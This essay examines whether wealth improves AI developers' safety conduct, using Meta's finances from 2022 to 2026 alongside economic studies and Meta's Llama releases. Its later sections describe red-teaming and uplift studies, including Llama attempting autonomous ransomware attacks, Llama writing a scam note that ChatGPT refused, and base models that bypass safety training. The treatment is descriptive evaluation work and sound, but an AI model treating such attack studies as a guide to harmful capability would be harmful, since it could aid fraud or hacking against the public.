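# Meta's AI Safety Record as a Test of Whether Wealth Improves Safety Conduct

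## The claim being tested and Meta's finances

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. About 3.6 billion people used its apps on an average day in September 2026, and nearly all of its revenue comes from advertising. Meta is also a large developer of artificial intelligence (AI). For years it paid for this work out of advertising profits, while rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic depended on investors. Even so, Meta's handling of AI risks has drawn some of the heaviest criticism in the field.

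This makes Meta a difficult case for a popular explanation of why AI companies cut corners on safety, called here the financial-pressure hypothesis: being short of money, or depending on investors and fast revenue, makes AI developers' safety conduct worse. Safety conduct means whatever a developer does about the risks of its AI, through testing, safeguards, release decisions, disclosure and its response when harm occurs. If a lack of money were the only cause of poor safety conduct, a wealthy company should have a good record.

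### How a shortage of money could weaken safety

The reasoning starts with cost. A developer pays for chips, data centres and staff long before a model earns anything, and keeps paying for computing each time somebody uses it. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports this point from Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, who added that investors' risk grows the longer a company takes to turn a profit. Until it does, the company depends on new investment or fast-growing sales, and both are easier to get with a steady run of impressive new models.

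Safety work competes for the same time and money. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can take weeks in which the model earns nothing. Safety researchers draw salaries and use computing time that product teams want. Safeguards that make a model refuse requests will annoy some paying customers. Much of the harm this work prevents would have fallen on people outside the company, so that benefit never appears in its accounts. When cash is short, or investors want growth by next quarter, managers cut work that nobody will miss right away. They shorten testing, leave safety positions unfilled, and release the model earlier.

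"We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure," Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a February 2026 interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, adding that the company's safety work made things harder still. He tied the pressure to economic survival and to keeping revenue growing tenfold a year. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion fundraising round only the week before, so he was plainly not describing a shortage of cash.

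Seven months later, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" could make the dangers of AI more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Amodei should have far less power over the matter, but agreed about the incentives and blamed an open race for market share and investors' money.

The best-known statement from employees is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter that thirteen current and former staff of AI companies published on June 4, 2024. They asked for the freedom to publicly raise concerns about risk. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that special corporate structures would not be enough to change this. Eleven of the thirteen listed OpenAI as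 a present or past employer, the other two listed Google DeepMind, and none listed Meta.

Strictly, that sentence in the letter is about incentive, not need. A company with $80 billion in the bank can also have a strong financial incentive to avoid oversight. People easily confuse "they profit from it" with "they can't afford not to". Meta's wealth is relevant to whether need drives bad conduct, but it has little bearing on the idea that companies, including rich ones, will do what is profitable.

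A company can also depend on investors without being short of cash, as Anthropic showed when it listed its shares in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and a further $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), but it also acquired public shareholders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the company makes safety decisions that hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to push back. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, likewise reported doubts about whether a safety-first culture can survive at a public company. Amodei, by contrast, said the stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing".

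Competition also puts pressure on developers, rich and poor alike. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the race between the big developers is bad at a time when more caution is needed. A developer with more money can hire more testers and buy more computing power for them, but it can't use that money to recover a month's lead that a rival gained during testing. If developers mainly fear losing time, wealth will relieve less of the pressure than the hypothesis suggests.

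### What one rich company can refute

The hypothesis has three versions, and people who appeal to it rarely say which they mean. The pressure claim, the most modest, is that more financial pressure makes a developer's safety conduct worse, other things equal. The sufficiency claim, which is much stronger, is that a developer free of financial pressure will behave safely. The ranking claim is that differences in money explain most of the differences in safety conduct between developers.

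Suppose that Meta was rich and behaved badly. Then the sufficiency claim is false. It covers every developer without money worries, so one exception is enough to sink it. (Amodei's remark about resolve leans towards the sufficiency claim without quite reaching it, since money can only strengthen a resolve that is already there.)

A defender of the sufficiency claim could fairly dispute the facts, replying that Meta's conduct was not so bad or that Meta was under financial pressure after all. But the defender can't treat the bad conduct as proof of hidden pressure, because then no company could ever count against the claim. Arguing that Meta's shareholders are pressure enough doesn't help much either. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls most of the votes, so other investors can sell their shares but cannot outvote him. And if having any shareholders counts as financial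 pressure, almost no developer is free of it, and the claim applies to almost none. It therefore makes sense to establish how much money Meta had before looking at what it did.

Bad conduct by Meta while it was rich does not count against the pressure claim, which concerns what the same developer would have done with less money. Meta might have behaved even worse if it had been poor. Similarly, a non-smoker with lung cancer refutes the idea that non-smokers never get lung cancer, but does not weaken the evidence linking smoking to cancer. Testing the pressure claim requires comparing one developer at richer and poorer times, or developers that are alike in everything except money. Studies of profit and safety in other industries come closer to that, and Meta's change in finances in 2026 allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

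How much a single case matters to the ranking claim depends on the number of developers. If five developers were ranked by wealth and by safety, and richer always meant safer, the rank correlation (a score from −1 to 1 for how well two orderings agree) would be 1. If the richest developer were instead the least safe and the other four stayed in the same order, the correlation would be 0. With *n* developers, it would be 1 − 6/(*n* + 1), which is about 0.45 for ten developers and 0.71 for twenty. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so one rich company with a bad record can greatly weaken the ranking claim.

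Meta's record alone can't show whether wealth improves safety conduct, because the overall pattern also depends on the other companies' records, which can't be inferred from Meta's. Meta also differs from its rivals in ways other than wealth. It runs social networks, and for years it released its main models with open weights, meaning that it published their trained parameters for download, so others could run and alter the models and Meta could not recall them. Either difference could be a confounder, a factor that varies along with wealth and could itself explain a difference in safety conduct. Wealth may improve safety conduct even if something peculiar to Meta outweighs that effect.

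### Meta's money from 2022 to 2026

Free cash flow is the main measure here of whether Meta had money to spare or was under financial pressure. It is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. Meta's capital spending is mostly on data centres and the equipment in them, and it also includes repayments on equipment that Meta leases in a way that resembles a loan.

The figures below are in billions of dollars. Those for 2022 and 2023 come from the annual results in Meta (2024), and those for 2024 and 2025 from the annual results in Meta (2026). Figures for the first half of 2026 come from Meta's second-quarter release (2026), with the first quarter calculated by subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals. Third-quarter revenue and operating profit come from Meta's October release (2026). Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit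 falls 37 pct* (2026) gives the quarter's advertising, capital spending and free cash flow.

| Period | Revenue | Advertising share | Operating profit | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 116.6 | 97.5% | 28.9 | 32.0 | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 134.9 | 97.8% | 46.8 | 28.1 | 43.0 |
| 2024 | 164.5 | 97.6% | 69.4 | 39.2 | 52.1 |
| 2025 | 201.0 | 97.6% | 83.3 | 72.2 | 43.6 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 56.3 | 97.7% | 22.9 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
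| Apr–Jun 2026 | 60.8 | 97.6% | 18.8 | 31.1 | 0.8 |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | 64.6 | 97.6% | 13.0 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

Meta appears to have had no money worries from 2023 to 2025. It ended each of those years with more than $40 billion in free cash flow, after paying for its data centres. Between 2022 and 2025 it spent $104 billion buying back its own shares, about two-thirds of its free cash flow for the period. Over the same four years Reality Labs, its virtual-reality and augmented-reality division, lost $67 billion. This money was financial slack, meaning resources beyond what Meta needed to keep operating, and Meta could have spent it on safety. As a generous hypothetical, a safety department of a thousand people costing $1 million each per year, including computing, would have cost $1 billion a year, or a little over 2% of Meta's free cash flow in 2025.

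The year 2022 is a less clear case. Operating profit was $28.9 billion, but free cash flow in the last quarter was only $5.3 billion. Meta began a restructuring that year, and its headcount fell by 22% during 2023. This gives some support to the argument that Meta was under financial pressure when it released its first Llama model in February 2023. However, Meta spent about $28 billion on its own shares in 2022, so it had cash, though its investors may well have been impatient.

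In January 2026 Meta expected capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that by October the company had raised the range to between $135 billion and $145 billion. The upper figure is twice what Meta spent in 2025. Free cash flow fell to almost zero in the second quarter, turned negative in the third, and will probably fall further in the fourth. Meta spent about $86 billion in the first nine months, so its forecast implies another $49 billion to $59 billion in the last three. Operations brought in $36.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, more than in any of the three quarters since. Unless cash from operations rises sharply, free cash flow for the final quarter will be far below zero.

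The shortfall arose because Meta chose to spend on AI infrastructure faster than cash came in, not because its business was weak. Cash from operations rose to about $97 billion in the first nine months of 2026, from roughly $80 billion in the same months of 2025. A self-imposed shortfall should probably still count as financial pressure when testing the pressure claim, since a tight budget constrains managers whatever its cause. For the sufficiency claim, 2026 is ambiguous evidence, and Meta's conduct from 2023 to 2025 is a better test.

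### Profit, cash and credit as measures of deep pockets

The measures of Meta's wealth diverged in 2026. In the second quarter, its operating profit was $18.8 billion but its free cash flow was only $0.8 billion. Most of the gap comes from how the two measures treat capital spending. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs assigned to the period, so it subtracts the cost of a data centre gradually, as depreciation over the centre's working life. Free cash flow subtracts the full cost as soon as Meta pays it. Meta spent $31.1 billion on capital projects that quarter and recorded only $6.4 billion of depreciation.

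Legal costs can have the opposite effect, reducing profit before they reduce cash flow. Meta's third-quarter operating profit fell 37% from a year earlier, largely because of a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. Meta will pay the states over about a decade, according to Gerut, and cash from operations was slightly higher than in the previous quarter. The negative free cash flow came from spending on data centres. In October, a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, but Meta plans to appeal.

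Free cash flow is also an imperfect measure of spare money. Meta cautions investors that it does not represent the amount available for discretionary spending, because the company has other bills to pay. In 2025 these included $18.4 billion for taxes on shares granted to employees. Free cash flow can also make a company look poorer than it is, because it subtracts capital spending, which is partly a matter of choice. A firm that could free up billions by cancelling a data centre isn't poor in the way that a start-up with six months of cash is.

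Meta's accounts don't state its borrowing capacity, meaning how much lenders would advance if asked, but its recent borrowing is a fair indication. Meta raised $29.9 billion of long-term debt in the last quarter of 2025 and $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. As a result, its cash and securities grew to $90.3 billion by the end of June 2026, even as its free cash flow disappeared. Meta can still raise money easily, but more of what it holds is now borrowed. Its cash and securities minus long-term debt fell from $49 billion at the end of 2024 to $23 billion a year later and under $7 billion in June 2026.

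Meta's next step is to sell shares, and it plans to create a class of non-voting stock in January 2027 that would let it raise money without loosening Zuckerberg's control. Meta told shareholders in a filing that it might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). If it does, it will depend on outside investors for its AI much as its younger rivals do, although it will have an advertising business that earns tens of billions of dollars a year to fall back on.

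### Meta's AI units and model families

- **December 2013.** Facebook, as the company then was, sets up a research laboratory, Facebook AI Research, under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The name later becomes Fundamental AI Research, and the initials FAIR stay.
- **February 2023.** Meta releases Llama, its first widely known family of language models, to researchers who apply for it. Llama 2 follows in July 2023 with open weights and a licence for commercial use.
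- **April 2024 to April 2025.** Llama 3, several updates to it and then Llama 4 come out, all with open weights.
- **June 2025.** Zuckerberg reorganises the company's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang, previously the head of the data company Scale AI.
- **2026.** Muse takes over from Llama as the name of Meta's main models, and also of its AI assistant. On October 12 Meta launches Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reported that Meta would not say whether it will publish the weights of either, though it had recently done so for another model, Muse Glimmer. In the company's October results Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable then available, so on Zuckerberg's own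 account none of the Llama models was one.

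## Theory and studies from other industries on money and safety

Economists and management researchers studied whether richer companies behave better long before the question arose about AI, and their theories disagree. Some suggest that wealth improves conduct because a richer company can more easily afford safety measures and has more to lose. Others suggest that it may not, because spare cash frees managers from outside scrutiny and even a rich company may be afraid to slow down when it is racing competitors.

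### Spare money and good conduct

According to slack resources theory, companies with money left over can afford things that don't pay off soon, such as cleaner factories or better relations with their neighbours. Waddock and Graves (1997), in *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link*, tested this by comparing the 1989 profits of 469 S&P 500 companies with ratings of their social conduct in 1990. The ratings combined the research firm Kinder, Lydenberg, Domini's scores on eight subjects, including employees, products and the environment, with weights set by three outside experts.

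Waddock and Graves found that more profitable companies had better ratings a year later, after allowing for size, debt and industry, but the link was weak. A company whose return on assets (profit as a share of everything it owns) was one standard deviation higher had a rating about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Profit, size, debt and industry together explained only 11% of the variation in ratings.

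Good ratings in 1990 were also associated with higher profits in 1991, so good management may produce both. Waddock and Graves conceded that some of the good conduct might be "posturing". This matters for safety because a company could improve its rating by giving more than 1.5% of its pre-tax earnings to charity, which doesn't make its products safer. *Slack-resources hypothesis*, a later test on 624 American companies from 2001 to 2007, again linked financial success to better social conduct, but the extra resources went to particular areas. Rich companies may therefore do more good on average without doing more for safety.

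Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, was much more pessimistic about spare cash. A company that funds itself doesn't have to show its plans to investors and lenders, who could refuse to back them. Its managers tend to like growth, which brings them power and higher pay, so they keep spending after the good projects run out. Jensen's main example was the oil industry after prices rose. The ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. The industry kept exploring even though estimates put the return at 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment.

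(Jensen used "free cash flow" to mean the cash left after a company has funded every project worth funding, which can differ a lot from the accounting measure used for Meta.)

Jensen was worried about shareholders' money, not harm to the public. Extending his argument to safety requires a further claim, that spare cash lets managers do more of whatever they already wanted. A cautious founder can delay a model for six months and absorb the cost, while a founder who is impatient with safety work can ignore it with no lender in a position to object. Meta before 2026 comes close to a pure case, since it had plenty of cash and shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg. However, it is far from clear that outside investors would have asked him for more safety testing, and they might well have asked for faster releases.

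### When a company can't be made to pay

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they lack the assets to pay what a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, so they have no more reason to be careful than if the damage were $30,000.

In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on precautions. An accident that does harm *h* happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The best choice for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a company whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, assuming it is risk-neutral and uninsured. It therefore spends more on precautions as its assets grow, until they cover the whole harm.

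In this invented example, an accident would do $1 billion of harm and a company can choose one of three levels of precaution. The last three columns show the company's expected total cost in millions of dollars, which is the cost of the precautions plus the average payout.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of accident | Company certain to pay in full | Company with $100 million | Rich company that pays one time in ten |
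|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Basic | 5 | 4% | 45 | 9 | 9 |
| Thorough | 25 | 1% | 35 | 26 | 26 |

A company that is certain to pay in full chooses thorough precautions, because 35 is the lowest figure in its column. A company with assets of $100 million chooses basic ones. It would take none if it had less than about $83 million, and thorough ones only if it had at least about $667 million. So far, this is a good argument that wealth makes companies safer.

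The model assumes, however, that a company is always held liable for the harm it does. The last column drops that assumption for a company with $100 billion in assets, whose victims trace the harm and win in court only one time in ten. The company could pay $1 billion with 1% of its assets, but its expected payout falls by nine-tenths, so it makes the same choice as the company with $100 million.

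Economists have often treated being unable to pay and escaping liability as one problem. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, proposed separating them. One reason to separate them is that they call for different remedies. In the example, a court could restore the rich company's incentive by awarding ten times the harm, since the company can pay $10 billion. A larger award would not give the small company any more reason to take care. Wealth makes it possible to deter a company, but a court or regulator still has to impose a large enough penalty.

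The table's figures are for strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing. If courts treat thorough precautions as proper care, the small company would choose them with only $500 million, and the rich one would choose them once its chance of having to pay reached one in two, instead of two in three.

For AI, this gives a rich developer an extra reason for care only when a harm is large enough to ruin a smaller rival, small enough for the rich developer to pay for, and traceable to its source. Meta still made an operating profit in the quarter when it settled with the state attorneys general, which few AI start-ups could have done. But if a criminal uses a downloaded model to write a scam, the victim will probably never learn which model it was. And a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars would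 make every developer, including Meta, judgment-proof.

### Races between developers

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each unit of safety cancels out one unit of capability. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' "enmity", *e*, is how much they mind losing to each other. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

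The model has no term for money. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team would set its own just below 0.2 and win, because a chance of just under 20% of winning without a disaster is better than losing, which is worth nothing to it. The leader anticipates this and chooses 0.3, where the second team could catch up only by setting its own safety level to 0. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If enmity were 0.5, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6.

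More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. In the version of the model where no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1. Two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five teams would each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

Money could still matter by buying capability, because a company with a long lead can be more careful. Wealth helps much less when a company is behind. In the model, when teams know only their own capability, the least capable teams choose the lowest safety levels. Meta was rich but not leading during the Llama years, so the model gives little reason to expect good safety conduct from it in that period.

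A reasonable objection is that the model assumes only first place counts, whereas Meta's advertising business would have survived coming third in AI. Meta may therefore have minded losing less than OpenAI did. If so, wealth did reduce the pressure on Meta, by lowering the stakes of the race. We can't tell from Meta's finances whether Zuckerberg saw it that way.

### Accidents at airlines and factories

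Researchers have studied airlines closely because crashes are hard to hide. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was stronger among smaller carriers.

A later result fits less well with the idea that a lack of money makes companies less safe. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10% that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. One possible explanation is that managers cut back on safety when doing so could still help them reach the goal, and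 stop when the goal is out of reach or already assured.

Rose's and Madsen's results are compatible because Rose looked at how profitable airlines were, while Madsen looked at how far they were from their own goals. An airline can be less profitable than most others and still be very close to a modest goal.

The best evidence on cash itself comes from *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), which used 43,721 yearly injury records from the workplaces of 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the following year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but that link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself in other years. Other differences between cash-rich companies and the rest may therefore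 explain the link. Comparing the cash holdings of Meta and its rivals in a single year would have the same problem.

Cohn and Wardlaw then looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and found three:

- After a law passed in 2004, American companies could bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- Credit markets seized up in 2007 and 2008, which hurt companies with a lot of debt about to fall due.
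- The price of oil swung widely, which changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses.

In all three events, injuries fell at companies that gained cash, or rose at those that lost it, relative to similar workplaces elsewhere. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that one standard deviation more cash flow would cut injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The events changed cash flow by much less. The tax holiday, for example, raised cash flow by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, so injuries actually fell by about 2.4%. The oil comparison relied on only 19 oil companies, and the two groups of workplaces in the credit crisis comparison were already on different trends before the crisis. Still, three unrelated events are unlikely to show the same pattern by chance, so the results do support the pressure claim.

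Much of the effect comes from financially weak companies. Cohn and Wardlaw checked this in the tax and oil comparisons and found that injuries responded more strongly to cash at companies with more debt. When they matched workplaces within the same industry, their estimates showed no clear fall in injuries from extra cash at a company with no debt. They also cite Dionne and colleagues (1997), who found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces become more dangerous after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders gain the power to demand cuts.

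### Pressure on profitable companies

Profitable companies are under pressure too, often to meet stock analysts' forecasts of their quarterly earnings. A company that falls just short can lose a lot of its market value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), in which the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel summarize their own work, gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent.

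Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, focused on companies that had met or just beaten earnings forecasts, on the theory that many had strained to do so. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the study covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011 and defined "just beaten" as by no more than two cents a share. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees in this group and 3.69 among the rest. After adjusting for other differences, the study found a gap of roughly 12%.

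Companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that narrowly beat them, so poor results alone can't explain the pattern. Caskey and Ozel found signs of heavier workloads and of cuts to spending that managers could easily postpone. The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts. In all three settings, someone penalises an unsafe company fairly soon. The weaker link there is what one would expect from Shavell's argument, and it suggests that outside enforcement can offset some of the financial pressure.

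Attention from the stock market may sometimes help safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* linked more analysts to fewer injuries, especially at companies with weak internal controls. Outsiders who watch a company closely may notice bad management as well as missed targets, much as Jensen argued. But UCLA Anderson Review also mentions research from 2020 in which worker safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies and took them off the stock market. Such buyouts usually add debt, which should have made safety worse if Cohn and Wardlaw are right, but perhaps getting rid of the quarterly forecast mattered more.

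A rich company can also put its own units under financial pressure. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was making billions of dollars a year, but the refinery's managers had a budget, and the parent company's profits helped them only if head office chose to share them.

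### What to expect of a company like Meta

These studies predict that more money improves safety least at companies like Meta, which from 2023 to 2025 had more cash and securities than long-term debt and was far from the financial distress of a failing airline. It should therefore have avoided the cuts that companies in such distress make, but another $10 billion would probably not have made it noticeably safer.

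Most of the injury effects in these studies are between 5% and 15%, while a single workplace's injury rate typically varied from one year to the next by about half the average rate. Money looks like one influence among many, and it would have to matter far more in AI than in factories for the ranking claim to hold.

Meta faces quarterly forecasts, but the pressure to meet them is probably weaker at the top of the company than at most public companies. Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote, so he can disappoint investors without losing his job, and he has done so more than once. A product team with a launch date and a growth target may still face as much pressure as a team elsewhere, for much the same reason as at BP's refinery.

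Meta's free cash flow disappeared and its debt rose in 2026. Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that its safety conduct would be somewhat worse that year, other things equal, but the change could easily be too small to see in one company's record.

### From injured workers to harm from AI

Most of these studies count injured employees, and an employer pays for much of the harm when its own workers get hurt. It loses production, pays more for insurance, and may have to offer higher wages for dangerous work. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, with many caveats, that each injury costs the company about $99,000. A company with spare cash therefore has a selfish reason to spend some of it on preventing injuries.

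An AI developer has less incentive to prevent harm than a factory owner does, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders, who may have no way to hold the developer responsible. Extra money could therefore do even less for AI safety than it did for factory safety. For the same reason, AI companies under pressure would probably cut safety work more readily than factory owners would.

Pollution is a closer comparison because it also falls largely on outsiders. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Thomas and colleagues found in a 2022 study that American companies released 15% more toxic material when they met or just beat their forecasts than when they missed or beat them by a wide margin. That is slightly larger than the 12% Caskey and Ozel found for injuries. Pressure to meet forecasts may therefore have a similar effect on outsiders and employees, but one comparison between two different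 kinds of harm is weak evidence.

Factory managers also know fairly well how to prevent most injuries, and can spend money on fixes such as replacing worn cables or training new workers. Some AI safety work is like this, such as hiring more testers, but researchers don't yet have reliable methods for aligning or monitoring the most capable models, so a company can't simply buy them. Injuries are also common enough to count, so carelessness at a factory shows up in its statistics within a year or two. An AI developer could neglect the risk of a catastrophe for many years without an accident, so studies of AI companies have to rely heavily on what the companies test, publish and release.

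## Llama's open-weight releases

Meta released four generations of Llama between February 2023 and April 2025, while it had plenty of spare cash. Much more capable models have since replaced all four, but they still matter for the sufficiency claim. If money were enough to produce safe behaviour, Meta should have tested these models thoroughly before releasing the weights and losing control of them.

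### Llama 1 and the leak

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered researchers a language model in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Meta approved applicants case by case, and the licence barred commercial use. Meta said it shared the model because few people outside the big companies could study one like it, which held back work on bias, toxic language and misinformation.

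Meta's own safety tests covered the same three subjects. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) ran four public benchmarks in *LLaMA*. The largest model did worse than the smallest on a toxicity test with about 100,000 prompts, and it answered truthfully only 57% of the time on another test. They conceded that these tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks". They reported no tests of whether the model would help with fraud, hacking or weapons.

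A copy of Llama's model card, a short document on the model's uses and limits, was posted on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The card warned that Llama had not been trained on human feedback. Developers normally use this feedback to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so Llama had little to stop it from answering them.

On March 3, a week after applications opened, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Users soon put copies on other sites. Meta filed takedown requests, as *Runaway LLaMA* reports, but these could not remove copies from people's own computers.

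Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before releasing Llama. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread. When asked to write a note from someone posing as a son who needs money, ChatGPT refused and Llama complied. But the misuse they cited was mild. People had used Llama to automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford had taken down a chatbot built on it because it gave wrong and troubling answers.

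A tight budget is unlikely to explain any of this. The senators asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers. That would have cost a tiny fraction of Meta's free cash flow even in 2022, a weak year. More likely, Meta's researchers treated Llama as ordinary academic work, where the custom was to publish a paper with some benchmark scores.

### Llama 2 and the model Meta held back

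Five months later Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download, and this time it did much more safety work. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) described training a chat version of the model on safety examples. More than 350 people took part in red teaming, or attacking the model to find its weaknesses. Human raters also judged its answers to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, though all the testing was in English.

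Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes but released only three. In a footnote to the Llama 2 paper, it said it was delaying the 34-billion-parameter model because of "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Meta deserves some credit for this, since it could have skipped the red teaming and nobody outside would have known. But Meta is one of the world's richest companies, and it could have hired more testers or held all four models until the last one was ready. Instead, it released the other three on schedule, including the 70-billion-parameter model, which was larger and more capable than the one it held back.

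Alongside the chat models, Meta released the base models, which had not gone through safety training. Anyone who found the chat model too cautious could download the base model instead.

The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found quite detailed information on Llama 2's safety measures but none on its training data. It also found no code for training or evaluating the model, and described the model card as giving the bare minimum. This weakens the argument that open release lets outsiders check a developer's work, since they could examine Llama 2's behavior but not the data or code used to train it.

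### The uplift studies for Llama 3.1

Meta's best-documented safety tests accompanied Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Meta measured the uplift of the largest version, which had 405 billion parameters. Uplift is how much more someone attempting harm can do with a model than without it.

Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees for the hacking study in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. Half were experts in offensive security, and the others had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each spent an hour trying to break into a practice system using the internet but no language model, then an hour on a different system of similar difficulty with Llama's help. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scanning the network to gaining full control of a machine.

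Novices completed 22% more phases with Llama and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases but were slightly faster. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent".

That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. As Wan and colleagues acknowledge, individual results varied so much that the study could detect only large effects. It can't rule out a true gain of 22% for novices, which would worry many security experts. Everyone also used Llama in the second hour, after an hour of practice, which would make the model look more useful than it was. But some participants had meetings to get to, and some hesitated to interrupt Llama's long answers, which would make it look less useful.

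Other tests in the same paper gave firmer evidence that Llama was poor at hacking. Wan and colleagues had it attempt a ransomware attack by itself in 85 runs. It found open ports efficiently, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. They did not try more elaborate prompting or extra tools, and noted that a skilled attacker might get better results with them.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* recommends that companies hosting Llama also run Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta released to detect and block harmful requests. This advice is useful to an honest cloud company, but a criminal who has downloaded Llama will run it without Llama Guard.

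*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the study of chemical and biological weapons, in which two-person teams had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. Control teams had only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts then scored each plan on how the attackers would obtain, produce, weaponise and deliver the agent.

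Llama did not significantly improve the scores overall, for either model size, or for chemical or biological attack plans. Meta judged that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of contributing to such attacks.

This study was better than the hacking one in several ways, including that it had a separate control group and that Meta ran a preliminary study to work out how many teams it needed. But Meta didn't publish the number of teams, the scores or the margin of error, so a reader can't tell how large an effect the study might have missed. Meta also didn't report whether the teams used a version of Llama that would refuse dangerous questions, which matters a great deal for a model that others can alter.

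Some later studies give more detail. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a similar comparison between an unreleased model and ordinary internet access. Its organisers invited more than 7,000 people and obtained 527 usable teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. It would be unfair to hold Meta in 2024 to a standard from 2026, but Meta could easily have stated its number of teams.

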